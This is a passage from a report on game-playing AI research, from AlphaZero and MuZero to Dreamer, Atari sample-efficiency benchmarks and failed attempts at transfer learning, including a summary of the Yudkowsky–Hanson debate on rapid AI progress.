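| Training time | 13 days | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Zero | Stockfish | Elmo |
| AlphaZero's result | won 61% | won 155, drew 839, lost 6 | won 91.2% |

The short training times depended on 5,000 TPUs that generated games and 16 newer ones that trained the network. During matches, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs. In the 2017 chess match, Stockfish had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed one minute per move. AlphaZero won the 2018 match, which gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and also beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong book of opening moves. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. The Go result is less impressive than it looks, because AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that was far weaker than the one trained for 40 days.

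*Learning to Play* calls it surprising that one architecture could handle all three games, and credits AlphaZero as the first program that was both general and strong. But AlphaZero still trained separately on each game, so nothing it learned in chess helped it with shogi. People also had to supply the rules and design the network's inputs and outputs for each game. For shogi, for example, they added inputs for captured pieces, which a player can put back on the board.

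All three games have two players with opposite interests, who take turns and see the whole board. AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator of the rules, both to look ahead and to work out who had won. MuZero, its successor, learned its own model for looking ahead.

### How early was the win?

The abstract of the 2016 AlphaGo paper says experts had thought a win against a professional was "at least a decade away". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated this that year. Ten years later, Moufarek and Bolton said much the same about the win against Lee Sedol, a much stronger opponent.

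The evidence behind the phrase is fairly thin. The AlphaGo paper cites three works for it, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A ten-year forecast from either of the first two would have run out before the match with Fan Hui. The 2014 work is a magazine article in which Coulom guessed that a program would win without a handicap in maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had made a similar guess in 2007, while complaining that the best programs "still can't beat good human players" (quoted in Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go*). Hsu's guess was close, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about nine years later.

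Other specialists gave no date. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), two of whom helped build the Go program Fuego, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that programs would "eventually" match the best humans. They also noted that progress had slowed after the rapid gains that followed Monte Carlo methods. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the probability of a program beating a professional was about 30% before the Fan Hui result and 90% after it.

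The AlphaGo paper's ratings allow a rough comparison of these guesses with the trend. GnuGo, which used methods from before 2006, rated 431, and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone rated 1,929. If that gap represents ten years of progress, programs gained about 150 points a year. At that pace, they would have reached Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 around 2022, and the 3,739 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol around 2027. Lee was somewhat weaker than that version, so the trend pointed to a win over a player like him in the mid-2020s.

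The calculation is crude, especially because much of the gain came soon after 2006. But it suggests that Coulom's guess was a sensible reading of the trend for a top player, and a little pessimistic for one of Fan Hui's strength. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui perhaps six or seven years earlier than the trend implied, and Lee perhaps eight or more years earlier.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published on the eve of the Lee Sedol match, Brundage argues that forecasters should not have relied on the old trend, because small teams with modest hardware had produced it. In his view, a forecaster who knew that a large, well-funded laboratory was about to work on Go should have expected a jump. This is a good point, but extra hardware during play explains only part of the jump. AlphaGo on one machine, with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, was 961 points above Crazy Stone, which had 32 ordinary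 processors. The much larger distributed system added only 250 more. Most of the gain came from the networks, which had themselves taken weeks to train on 50 graphics processors.

A warning sign had come a few months before the match with Fan Hui, when four of AlphaGo's developers published a network that imitated expert moves. It won 11% of its games against Pachi without any search. This was weak play, but it showed that a network could learn some of the intuition that programmers had failed to write down.

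### Stronger with less human knowledge

The forecasts above are about when a program would win, not whether it would play better with less human knowledge. On that question, some specialists leaned toward thinking that more knowledge would help. Schaeffer and colleagues expected Go programs to improve by adding "a dash of knowledge" to their random playouts, such as small patterns of stones with known good replies. They also wrote that nobody had yet found a truly successful way for a program to learn any game well from its rules alone. Three and a half years later, AlphaZero had done much of this for three of the hardest board games, though people helped set it up for each one.

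Self-play was an old idea. Samuel's checkers program had used it, and in the 1990s a neural network called TD-Gammon used it to reach master level at backgammon. But no earlier program had both learned this way without expert features and beaten the best specialised programs. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that the computer scientist Satinder Singh, in a commentary on AlphaGo Zero, wrote that reinforcement learning could do much better than relying on human expertise.

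Forecasters can learn different lessons from these two surprises. They could have narrowed the error about the date by watching budgets and early results from neural networks. The finding about human knowledge concerned which methods work, and extrapolating Go ratings would not have revealed it.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also revived an argument between the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because broad competence would need a lot of knowledge and many specialised parts, which would come from many firms.

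Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argues that Go went differently. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, which, on the view he disputes, a newcomer would need, and still became stronger. DeepMind pulled far ahead of its rivals with a simpler program than theirs, and it did not depend on a market of specialised suppliers. Programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admits that even he lost money betting against AlphaGo's pace.

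He also considers the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. He replies that people had the same closed world and still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. In his view, anyone who thinks the real world is different should write down exactly what makes it so hard to learn, and then watch for evidence that they are wrong.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that work across many fields and beat humans at particular tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. But in practice, he said, people solve most software problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is the main difficulty. He argued that to learn whether broad intelligence needs complexity, one should look at the broadest systems available,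 such as the human brain, because a strong but narrow system that happens to be simple provides little evidence about it.

Hanson is right that skill at Go is little evidence of competence across a whole economy. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million practice games in its longer run, each with an exact result, and no company can practice product launches that way. Yudkowsky's comparison with human players shows how fast a program can learn under those conditions, but it doesn't show how many real tasks offer them. Hanson overlooks, however, that a single simple method replaced nearly all of the tools, hand-made patterns and carefully chosen features that earlier Go programs had combined. The complexity of existing software is therefore weak evidence that a problem requires complexity.

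AlphaZero's results came less than two months later and supported Yudkowsky on one point, since the same simple method also beat the heavily engineered programs for chess and shogi. They did not weaken Hanson's main claim, because each network still played only one game. DeepMind's lead didn't last. Volunteers used its published methods to build Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single team could keep such a discovery to itself.

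Large language models bear more directly on the dispute, because one network with a fairly uniform design can do many kinds of task. That counts against the view that breadth requires a separate component for each field. But several companies have built comparable models, so this breadth doesn't show that one project will leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky later said that systems had begun to generalise with even less architectural complexity than he had expected. He also came to think that more computing power alone might bring AI to human level or somewhat beyond, without the self-improvement that his side of the 2008 debate relied on.

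## Learning the rules from play: MuZero and Dreamer

AlphaZero relied on an exact simulator of each game's rules. During the search, the simulator worked out the position after each move, supplied the legal moves, and detected when the game was over (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). Such a simulator is easy to write for chess, but nobody can write an equally exact one for a robot's surroundings, and Atari agents normally have to play without one.

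DQN and its successors did not need to be given a game's rules because they never looked ahead. They are *model-free*, meaning that they learn which actions lead to higher scores without learning to predict what will happen next in the game. In 2019, the best chess and Go programs searched ahead, and the best Atari agents were model-free. DeepMind's MuZero, which appeared that November, did well at all three by learning its own world model to predict the results of its actions.

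### How MuZero looks ahead

The obvious approach is to train a network to predict the next screen and then search through predicted screens. This is very slow, and the network spends most of its capacity on details that make no difference to play. MuZero predicts only what its search needs, which is the reward, the value and the policy. It uses three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The *representation* function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
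- The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The *prediction* function estimates which actions are promising and how much reward is still to come: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

Suppose MuZero compares two plans in Breakout, each two actions long (the numbers are invented). For the first, the dynamics function predicts rewards of 1 and then 0, and the prediction function values the resulting state at 10. For the second, the predicted rewards are 0 and then 1, and the final state is valued at 12. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, the first plan is worth 1 + 0 + 0.994 × 10 = 10.9 and the second 0 + 0.997 + 0.994 × 12 = 12.9. The second scores higher even though it breaks a brick later. MuZero uses an adapted version of AlphaZero's search to run 50 simulations like this for each Atari decision and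 800 for each board-game move.

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of its own recorded play. It encodes the first observation and then runs the dynamics function through the next five actions that it really took. Training reduces the total error over these steps:

Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)], for k = 0 to 5,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The targets are the actual reward u, the move probabilities π from the search, and the return z. In board games z is the final result, and in Atari it is ten steps of real reward plus an estimate of the rest. Nothing requires the hidden state to resemble the screen. The ball's position affects future reward, so the hidden state has to keep track of it, but it can ignore the colour of the border.

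MuZero plays without being given the full rules, but it does get some information about them. It receives the legal moves in the current position, though not in the future positions it searches. Engineers also designed its inputs for each board game. In chess, they gave it the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

### What MuZero achieved

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network. In Go, its model worked about as well as the real rules even when searches lasted 10 seconds, a hundred times longer than the searches used in training. This is good evidence that MuZero had learned something close to the rules, at least for the positions that matter in strong play.

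On the 57 Atari games, MuZero's median human-normalised score was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%, compared with 1,921% and 4,025% for R2D2, the best earlier agent. However, it scored below the human tester in six games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0. Engadget's *DeepMind's latest AI can master games without being told their rules* called it better at Atari than all of DeepMind's earlier algorithms, including Agent57. That is true of average scores but not of breadth, since Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. A learned model doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards, because it can't learn to predict rewards until some have occurred in play.

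Looking ahead during play also helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per decision, and MuZero played well even when it followed its policy network without searching. Search was more useful during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced search-based training with Q-learning in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

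MuZero extended one algorithm from board games to video games, but it still needed a new network for every game. Its model also allowed only one possible result for each action, and it did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. The method has proved useful outside games, where it helps compress YouTube videos, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*.

### Dreamer: practice inside a learned model

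The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, practice in a world model. MuZero searches its model before each move, whereas the first three versions of Dreamer train a policy on imagined play and then act without looking ahead. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

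DreamerV3 compresses each observation into a compact code. Its world model keeps a running memory of past codes and actions, which it uses to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Unlike MuZero's model, it also has to reconstruct the original image from the code, so DreamerV3 can learn a lot about a game before it finds any reward. When Hafner and colleagues removed different training signals, they found that DreamerV3 depended mostly on this reconstruction.

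To practise, DreamerV3 starts from a moment in its recorded play and simulates what follows. A network called the *actor* picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and this repeats for up to 16 steps. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the rewards beyond that point. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to better returns than the critic predicted. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that this should save data because the agent needs real play only to build the model and can do its trial and error inside it.

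Using one configuration for very different tasks is hard, partly because rewards vary so much in size. Where DQN clipped them, DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1).

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.91, so the network can tell them apart without predicting huge values. DreamerV3 also divides returns by their typical range when it trains the actor, but only if that range is greater than 1. The threshold keeps it from magnifying noise in games where it has found almost no reward.

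DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots, and did better than specialised methods on most of them. It beat MuZero on Atari at 200 million frames per game, using a fraction of the computing power.

But as Luo and colleagues point out, DreamerV3 trains a separate world model and policy for each task, though its range of tasks is unusually wide. Hafner and colleagues left training a single world model across many domains to future work. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) has since reported a human-normalised score of 110.4% for one model on a set of 26 Atari games, compared with 114.2% for STORM, which learns each game separately. This shows that games can share a model with little loss in score, but not that the model can play a game outside the set.

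### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, a game of digging and building in a randomly generated 3D world. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, including an iron pickaxe. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, learned to get diamonds from recordings of human play followed by reinforcement learning, using 720 graphics processors for nine days.

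DreamerV3 used no human data and trained on one graphics processor for nine days. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond at least once within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at Minecraft's normal speed, but this doesn't mean the agents could do so reliably. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 completes the task only occasionally. DreamerV3 also used an established setting that made blocks easier to break, because a policy that picks actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down.

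Dreamer 4, by contrast, learned without playing the real game at all. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy through imagined play.

In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. A vision-language model that imitated the same human recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only about seven episodes (0.7%), guided by a fixed list of intermediate tasks. The diamond result is therefore a proof of concept, and it isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's because Dreamer 4 learned from human recordings without live practice.

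The world model was a clearer advance. A person could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier model. In another test, Dreamer 4 trained on video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions, but with recorded actions only from the ordinary one. When predicting the effects of actions in the other two, it still achieved 76% of the gain in image accuracy that came from having all the action data. Video without recorded actions, which is far more plentiful, could therefore supply much of what a world model needs.

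### Strong agents with weak models

An agent can play well even if its world model is poor. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tested this on five agents by freezing their finished world models, training new policies entirely inside them and then running those policies in the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The agent STORM scored 18.7 with its original policy but −21.0 with the new one, and DIAMOND's score fell from 19.7 to −9.6. The frozen models made balls disappear or change direction for no reason. In the same test on 26 Atari games, the new policies for DreamerV3, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM each did worse than the original policies in at least 22 games.

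One explanation is that an agent keeps correcting its model with new data during normal training, so the model only has to be accurate near the agent's current style of play. The evidence for this is mixed, because freezing the model partway through training hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND but not Simulus. Each agent also had only one training run. Still, the drops are too large to say that these agents had learned the rules of Pong. They had learned enough to improve one policy, which may not be enough to pursue a different goal in the same game.

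### The Frostbite objection

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) raised an objection that centered on the ability to pursue different goals. It compared DQN with people at Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, DQN reached less than 10% of the level of a human tester who had played for two hours. An improved version eventually reached 83%, but after two hours it was barely better than random play.

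Two of the paper's authors tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play and practicing for at most 20 minutes, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in their best sessions, compared with the tester's average of 4,335. The experiment was informal and compares best sessions with an average, but the difference in learning speed is very large.

Lake and colleagues also listed new goals that a person could adopt immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice floe exactly once. DQN would need substantial retraining for each goal. They argued that people build a model of how the game works and can use it to pursue whatever goal they choose.

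A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because a machine that learns like a person would also need rich prior knowledge. This is a good reply if the aim is human-like learning, but it means that hours of play alone don't show how well an algorithm learns from scratch.

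### Human-level scores after two hours

Researchers later created a benchmark called Atari 100k to measure how quickly systems learn. It has 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each, or just under two hours of play. It does not include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapted MuZero for this test. With so little play, MuZero's model could not learn enough from rewards alone, so the new agent, EfficientZero, also trains its model to make each predicted hidden state match the encoding of the screen that actually followed. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step. Without this change, EfficientZero's median score fell from 109% to 34%.

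Two smaller changes also helped. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, because in a game like Pong it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. It also relies less on the outcomes of old games, which reflect an earlier and weaker policy, and uses fresh searches to estimate how the current policy would do.

| After two hours of play | Mean | Median | Frostbite score |
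|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (learned video model) | 44% | 14% | 255 |
| SPR (model-free) | 70% | 42% | 1,822 |
| MuZero | 56% | 23% | 255 |
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% | 296 |
| Human tester | 100% | 100% | 4,335 |

EfficientZero was the first agent to reach a human-level median score across the 26 games after two hours of play, and it roughly equalled DQN's results with 500 times less data. It beat the human tester in 14 of the games, but in Frostbite it reached only 5% of the human level, well behind SPR. Hafner and colleagues note that EfficientZero reset levels early to get more varied data, which makes it hard to compare with other agents.

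Planning also turned out not to be essential. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) introduced BBF, a model-free agent that matched EfficientZero in at most a quarter of the computing time. BBF uses a larger network than DQN, updates it 32 times as often per action, and periodically resets some of the weights so that it doesn't get stuck on early experience. It borrows one idea from world models, learning to predict its own encodings of future screens, but it never plans with those predictions.

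Progress since then has been slower. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) averaged the estimates of five BBF networks, which raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but took about eight times as much computation. Both versions used fewer updates than the full BBF, which had already passed 100%. Human-level results are still not routine. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a median of 49% for DreamerV3 and 34% for its own new agent.

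These results answer much of the objection about speed, at least on average and for agents that start from scratch, but not the objection about flexibility. Each agent still learns one game for one purpose. An agent that has spent two hours learning to maximise its Frostbite score has no obvious way to start collecting fish instead.

### Was the combination expected?

Combining planning with a learned model was an old idea. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from the early 1990s, alternated between gaining real experience, learning a model and practising with it. In April 2016, Lake and colleagues called combining model-based and model-free learning an "especially promising" area for cognitive scientists and engineers to work on together. Schrittwieser and colleagues say the closest precursor to MuZero is perhaps value prediction networks, a 2017 method that also planned with a model that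 predicted rewards and values.

The results from learned models in Atari gave less reason for confidence. SimPLe, from March 2019, learned to predict Atari screens and trained a policy on those predictions. Other researchers soon showed that a well-tuned model-free agent could do about as well with the same amount of play. Even the MuZero paper said that earlier learned models in Atari "lag behind well-tuned, model-free methods, even in terms of data efficiency". Ye and colleagues recalled in 2021 that many researchers had doubted whether learned models could save data at all when an agent sees only images.

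So the direction was widely expected, but probably not the timing. Someone who followed only the Atari scores in mid-2019 had little reason to expect a model-based agent to take the lead within months. Work on models that predict value instead of pixels was a better clue, though it had not yet produced strong results in Atari. None of these statements gave a date or a probability, so they can't count as successful forecasts of MuZero. The doubters were also partly right, since BBF later learned Atari games just as quickly without planning.

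## Attempts at transfer that fell short, 2016 to 2019

DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero all began each new game with an untrained network. OpenAI wanted a single agent that carried what it learned from one game to the next. OpenAI (2016) listed "Solve a wide variety of games using a single agent" among its technical goals that June, and in December it released Universe, a platform for training such an agent. Agents did not achieve this transfer over the next three years. Researchers measured how far short they fell, while the most impressive new agents each played a single game.

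### OpenAI Universe

Universe let an agent use a computer roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Each program ran on its own remote desktop, and the agent connected to it over a network. In principle this worked for any software, because it didn't require the program's source code or a special emulator. The first release had over 1,000 environments, including Atari games, Flash games and 80 small browser tasks such as clicking a particular button. Only a few hundred of the environments gave a reward.

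OpenAI's launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), says that agents of the time did not carry their experience over to new tasks. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in Universe to "quickly master unfamiliar, difficult environments", which it called a major step towards general intelligence. It modelled Universe on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which error rates had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, told MIT Technology Review that the most important result would be general-purpose algorithms that learn across many domains and apply that experience to a new problem. OpenAI also promised a benchmark for transfer within weeks.

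The early results were respectable, but they came from agents learning single tasks. After an hour of training, an agent playing Pong at four times the usual speed scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. Reinforcement learning also worked on several Flash racing games. In some browser tasks, agents had trouble finding any reward by exploring, so OpenAI trained them to imitate recordings of people instead. OpenAI admitted in its announcement that solving Universe as a whole was far beyond the techniques of the time.

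Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) said the company had been unable to get good results from Universe, and gave three technical reasons:

- The environments ran asynchronously. An Atari emulator normally waits for the agent's next action, but a Universe game kept going while the agent computed, and over the public internet each screen arrived about 80 milliseconds late.
- The games could run only in real time. DQN had trained on about 38 days of play per game, which would take 38 days in one copy of a Universe game, though OpenAI could run dozens of copies at once.
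- Universe often had to work out the state of a game from the screen, which was unreliable. In many Flash games a neural network read the score from the displayed digits, so a misread digit could become a false reward.

OpenAI dropped Universe in favour of Gym Retro, which ran console games in emulators and read the score from the console's memory.

Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on Universe's browser tasks, later gave a different explanation. In Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he calls the project "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets a reward so rarely that it learns almost nothing, however much computing power it uses. In his view, the agent first needs good internal representations of what is on the screen and what it means. Developers now get these by starting with a large language model and then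 training it to use a computer. Karpathy thinks the field's turn to games in those years was "a bit of a misstep".

Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about what would happen next. If engineering had been the main obstacle, transfer should have improved once Gym Retro fixed the engineering problems, but it improved only a little. When OpenAI expanded Gym Retro to over 1,000 games in May 2018, its *Gym Retro* (2018) described transfer between levels of one game as "the easier problem" and said that the full collection would probably need techniques nobody had developed yet. This supports Karpathy's explanation, although he was speaking with nearly nine years of hindsight.

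### The Sonic contest

OpenAI tested the easier problem with Sonic the Hedgehog, a series of games in which the player runs and jumps through obstacle courses. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) took 58 levels from three very similar Sonic games and held out 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reused objects and scenery from the training levels in new layouts. An agent could train on the other 47 levels for as long as its developers liked, then had a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, to learn each test level. It earned up to 9,000 points for progress toward the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for finishing quickly.

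Four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour. The table compares their average with those of several algorithms.

| Player | Earlier practice on the training levels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two hours | 7,438 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| Rainbow | No | 2,749 |
| JERK | No | 1,904 |
| PPO | No | 1,489 |

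PPO is a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Training one PPO network on all 47 levels before the test doubled its score, which is real evidence of transfer. But Rainbow, the improved version of DQN, gained only 8% from the same kind of preparation, and the best agent with transfer beat the best one without it by 14%. PPO without transfer also lost to JERK, an algorithm that uses no information from the screen. JERK runs right, jumps now and then, and repeats the button sequences that scored well.

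Part of the difficulty is that Sonic sometimes has to go backwards. In one level, an average player has to move left for 20 to 30 seconds to advance. The reward depends on how far right Sonic gets, so it gives the agent no information about when to turn around.

OpenAI then opened the problem to everyone in a contest. 923 teams registered, 229 submitted agents, and the final used 11 new levels built by skilled designers. In the results OpenAI published in June 2018, the winner scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, compared with 4,070 for OpenAI's own PPO agent with transfer. Humans averaged 7,438, but on different levels, so the gap between them and the winner is approximate. The second-placed team scored 4,446 with a version of Rainbow that learned every level from scratch. The team had tried training the agent on other levels first and found that this made it worse.

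Two months of work by hundreds of teams produced a modest improvement, mostly from tuning known algorithms. Agents trained on 47 levels of Sonic did barely better on a new level than well-tuned agents that started from scratch.

### How many levels does an agent need?

One possible reason is that 47 levels are far too few. To find out how many would be enough, OpenAI researchers built CoinRun, a much simpler game in which the player crosses a level from left to right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the end. A program generates the levels, so their number is unlimited. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on different numbers of levels and then tested them on new levels without further learning.

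| Training levels | Solved, training levels | Solved, new levels | Solved, new levels, with DQN's smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 90.0% |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new levels, even though the rules, controls and goal were the same. It needed thousands of training levels to close most of the gap between its performance on training levels and on new ones. A larger network and added randomness during training both helped a lot. In a maze game that also required memory, a gap of more than five percentage points remained after 32,000 training levels.

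Procgen extended the test to 16 games, including CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in most Atari games. These agents got through the first several levels of most games and appeared to be making good progress. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The Atari agents that failed in slightly altered modes of the same game fit this pattern.

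An agent trained on enough variety could still learn one game well. In a contest run by the game-software company Unity, agents climbed a tower whose floors changed between versions. According to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*, the best agent averaged 19.4 floors on versions it had never seen, about as many as experienced human players. Alex Nichol, first author on the Sonic benchmark paper, developed the agent.

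These results suggest that slow or unreliable software wasn't Universe's only problem. If an agent needs thousands of levels of one simple game to handle a new level of it, a few hundred unrelated games with rewards were probably far too few to prepare it for a new game. The comparison isn't exact, since nobody trained a single network on all of Universe and measured the result. Procgen's experiments don't settle the question because they trained a separate network for each game.

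### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

The largest efforts of these years instead focused on one very complicated game at a time. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for control of a map, and each player chooses one of over 100 characters, called heroes. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had started to beat amateur teams under restricted rules. That August it won a best-of-three match against players in the top 0.05%, most of whom had played professionally. OpenAI reported the next day that the system had lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately given it an awkward set of heroes.

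In April 2019, after ten months of training by self-play, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match allowed only 17 heroes and left out some items, so OpenAI Five had mastered a large part of Dota 2 but not all of it. Even within this one game, the developers needed a special technique, which they called "surgery", to keep the trained weights when they changed the network or when the game was updated (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

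DeepMind chose StarCraft II, in which players build an economy and command armies while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, which by October 2019 ranked above 99.8% of players on the official server. AlphaStar played the full game, with limits on how fast it could act and a camera view like a human player's. It played its opponents anonymously, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done against people who could study it over many games.

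AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of players. It then improved by playing in a league of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. This prevented the agents from cycling through strategies, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The league trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days.

Imitating human play was essential to AlphaStar. In a smaller experiment on one map, it reached a rating of 1,540 with full use of human data and 149 without any, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Random exploration almost never produces the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well, so the agent had to learn that strategy from human data.

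Neither agent could do anything outside its game. Each received lists of units and their properties and chose from actions specific to its game, so neither could take a screen of Pong as input. AlphaStar didn't even use one network for all of StarCraft II. DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each of the game's three races, which have different units. DeepMind (2019) expected AlphaStar's methods to apply to many other domains, but this was a claim about reusing the algorithm, and DQN's results had already supported a similar claim in 2015.

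### What a forecaster could have seen in 2017

There were reasons for optimism about transfer at the time. Deep learning had advanced quickly, OpenAI was well funded and had made transfer a priority, and the same kind of investment had just produced a jump in Go. In a 2017 forecast, Miles Brundage expected an impressive transfer result. There was also some early evidence from several research groups, reviewed by Nichol and colleagues, who describe findings between 2015 and 2017 that training on some Atari games could speed up learning on others. But the gains were usually fairly small, and a careful forecaster could have given that more weight than OpenAI's plans.

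The weakness was also public. In the month Universe launched, an article reprinted by Scientific American (2016) quoted the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo as saying that a network trained to navigate a maze was lost if the maze's colour changed. A forecaster could also have noticed that all of OpenAI's launch examples involved learning a particular task, and that the transfer benchmark, promised within weeks, was slow to appear.

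The solution was harder to see, but some people came close. In the same week as the launch, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in a keynote at NIPS, the field's main conference. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top, while most of the cake was unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. His reasoning was based on how much information each provides. In slides from the following month, LeCun (2017) estimated that a reward provides a few bits occasionally, while predicting missing parts of the data, such as the next frames of a video, provides millions of bits per example. According to the abstract of the keynote, *Predictive Learning*, models learned this way were necessary for common sense and for reinforcement learning that plans ahead.

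OpenAI similarly wrote in its 2016 goals that learning games quickly would require "significant advances in generative models", meaning models that learn to produce data like their training examples. So LeCun and OpenAI had both identified the general ingredient, knowledge acquired by prediction before any rewards, before Universe failed, but neither singled out text. LeCun mentioned it alongside images and video, but his main example was video, and large language models did not yet exist.

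On launch day, Clark (2016), also at OpenAI, suggested in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that the new competition in AI was over environments and computing power instead of fixed datasets. Computing power did matter a great deal, but on Karpathy's account the missing piece came from a fixed dataset, the text of the internet.

In early 2018, OpenAI's *Requests for Research 2*, a list of suggested projects for newcomers, proposed recording play from ten Atari games, training a Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) to predict the recordings, and then adapting it to an eleventh game. It asked how large the network would have to be for training on the first ten games to help with the eleventh. A forecaster who read this would have known which experiment to watch for, though the proposal gave no date and no estimate of its chance of success.

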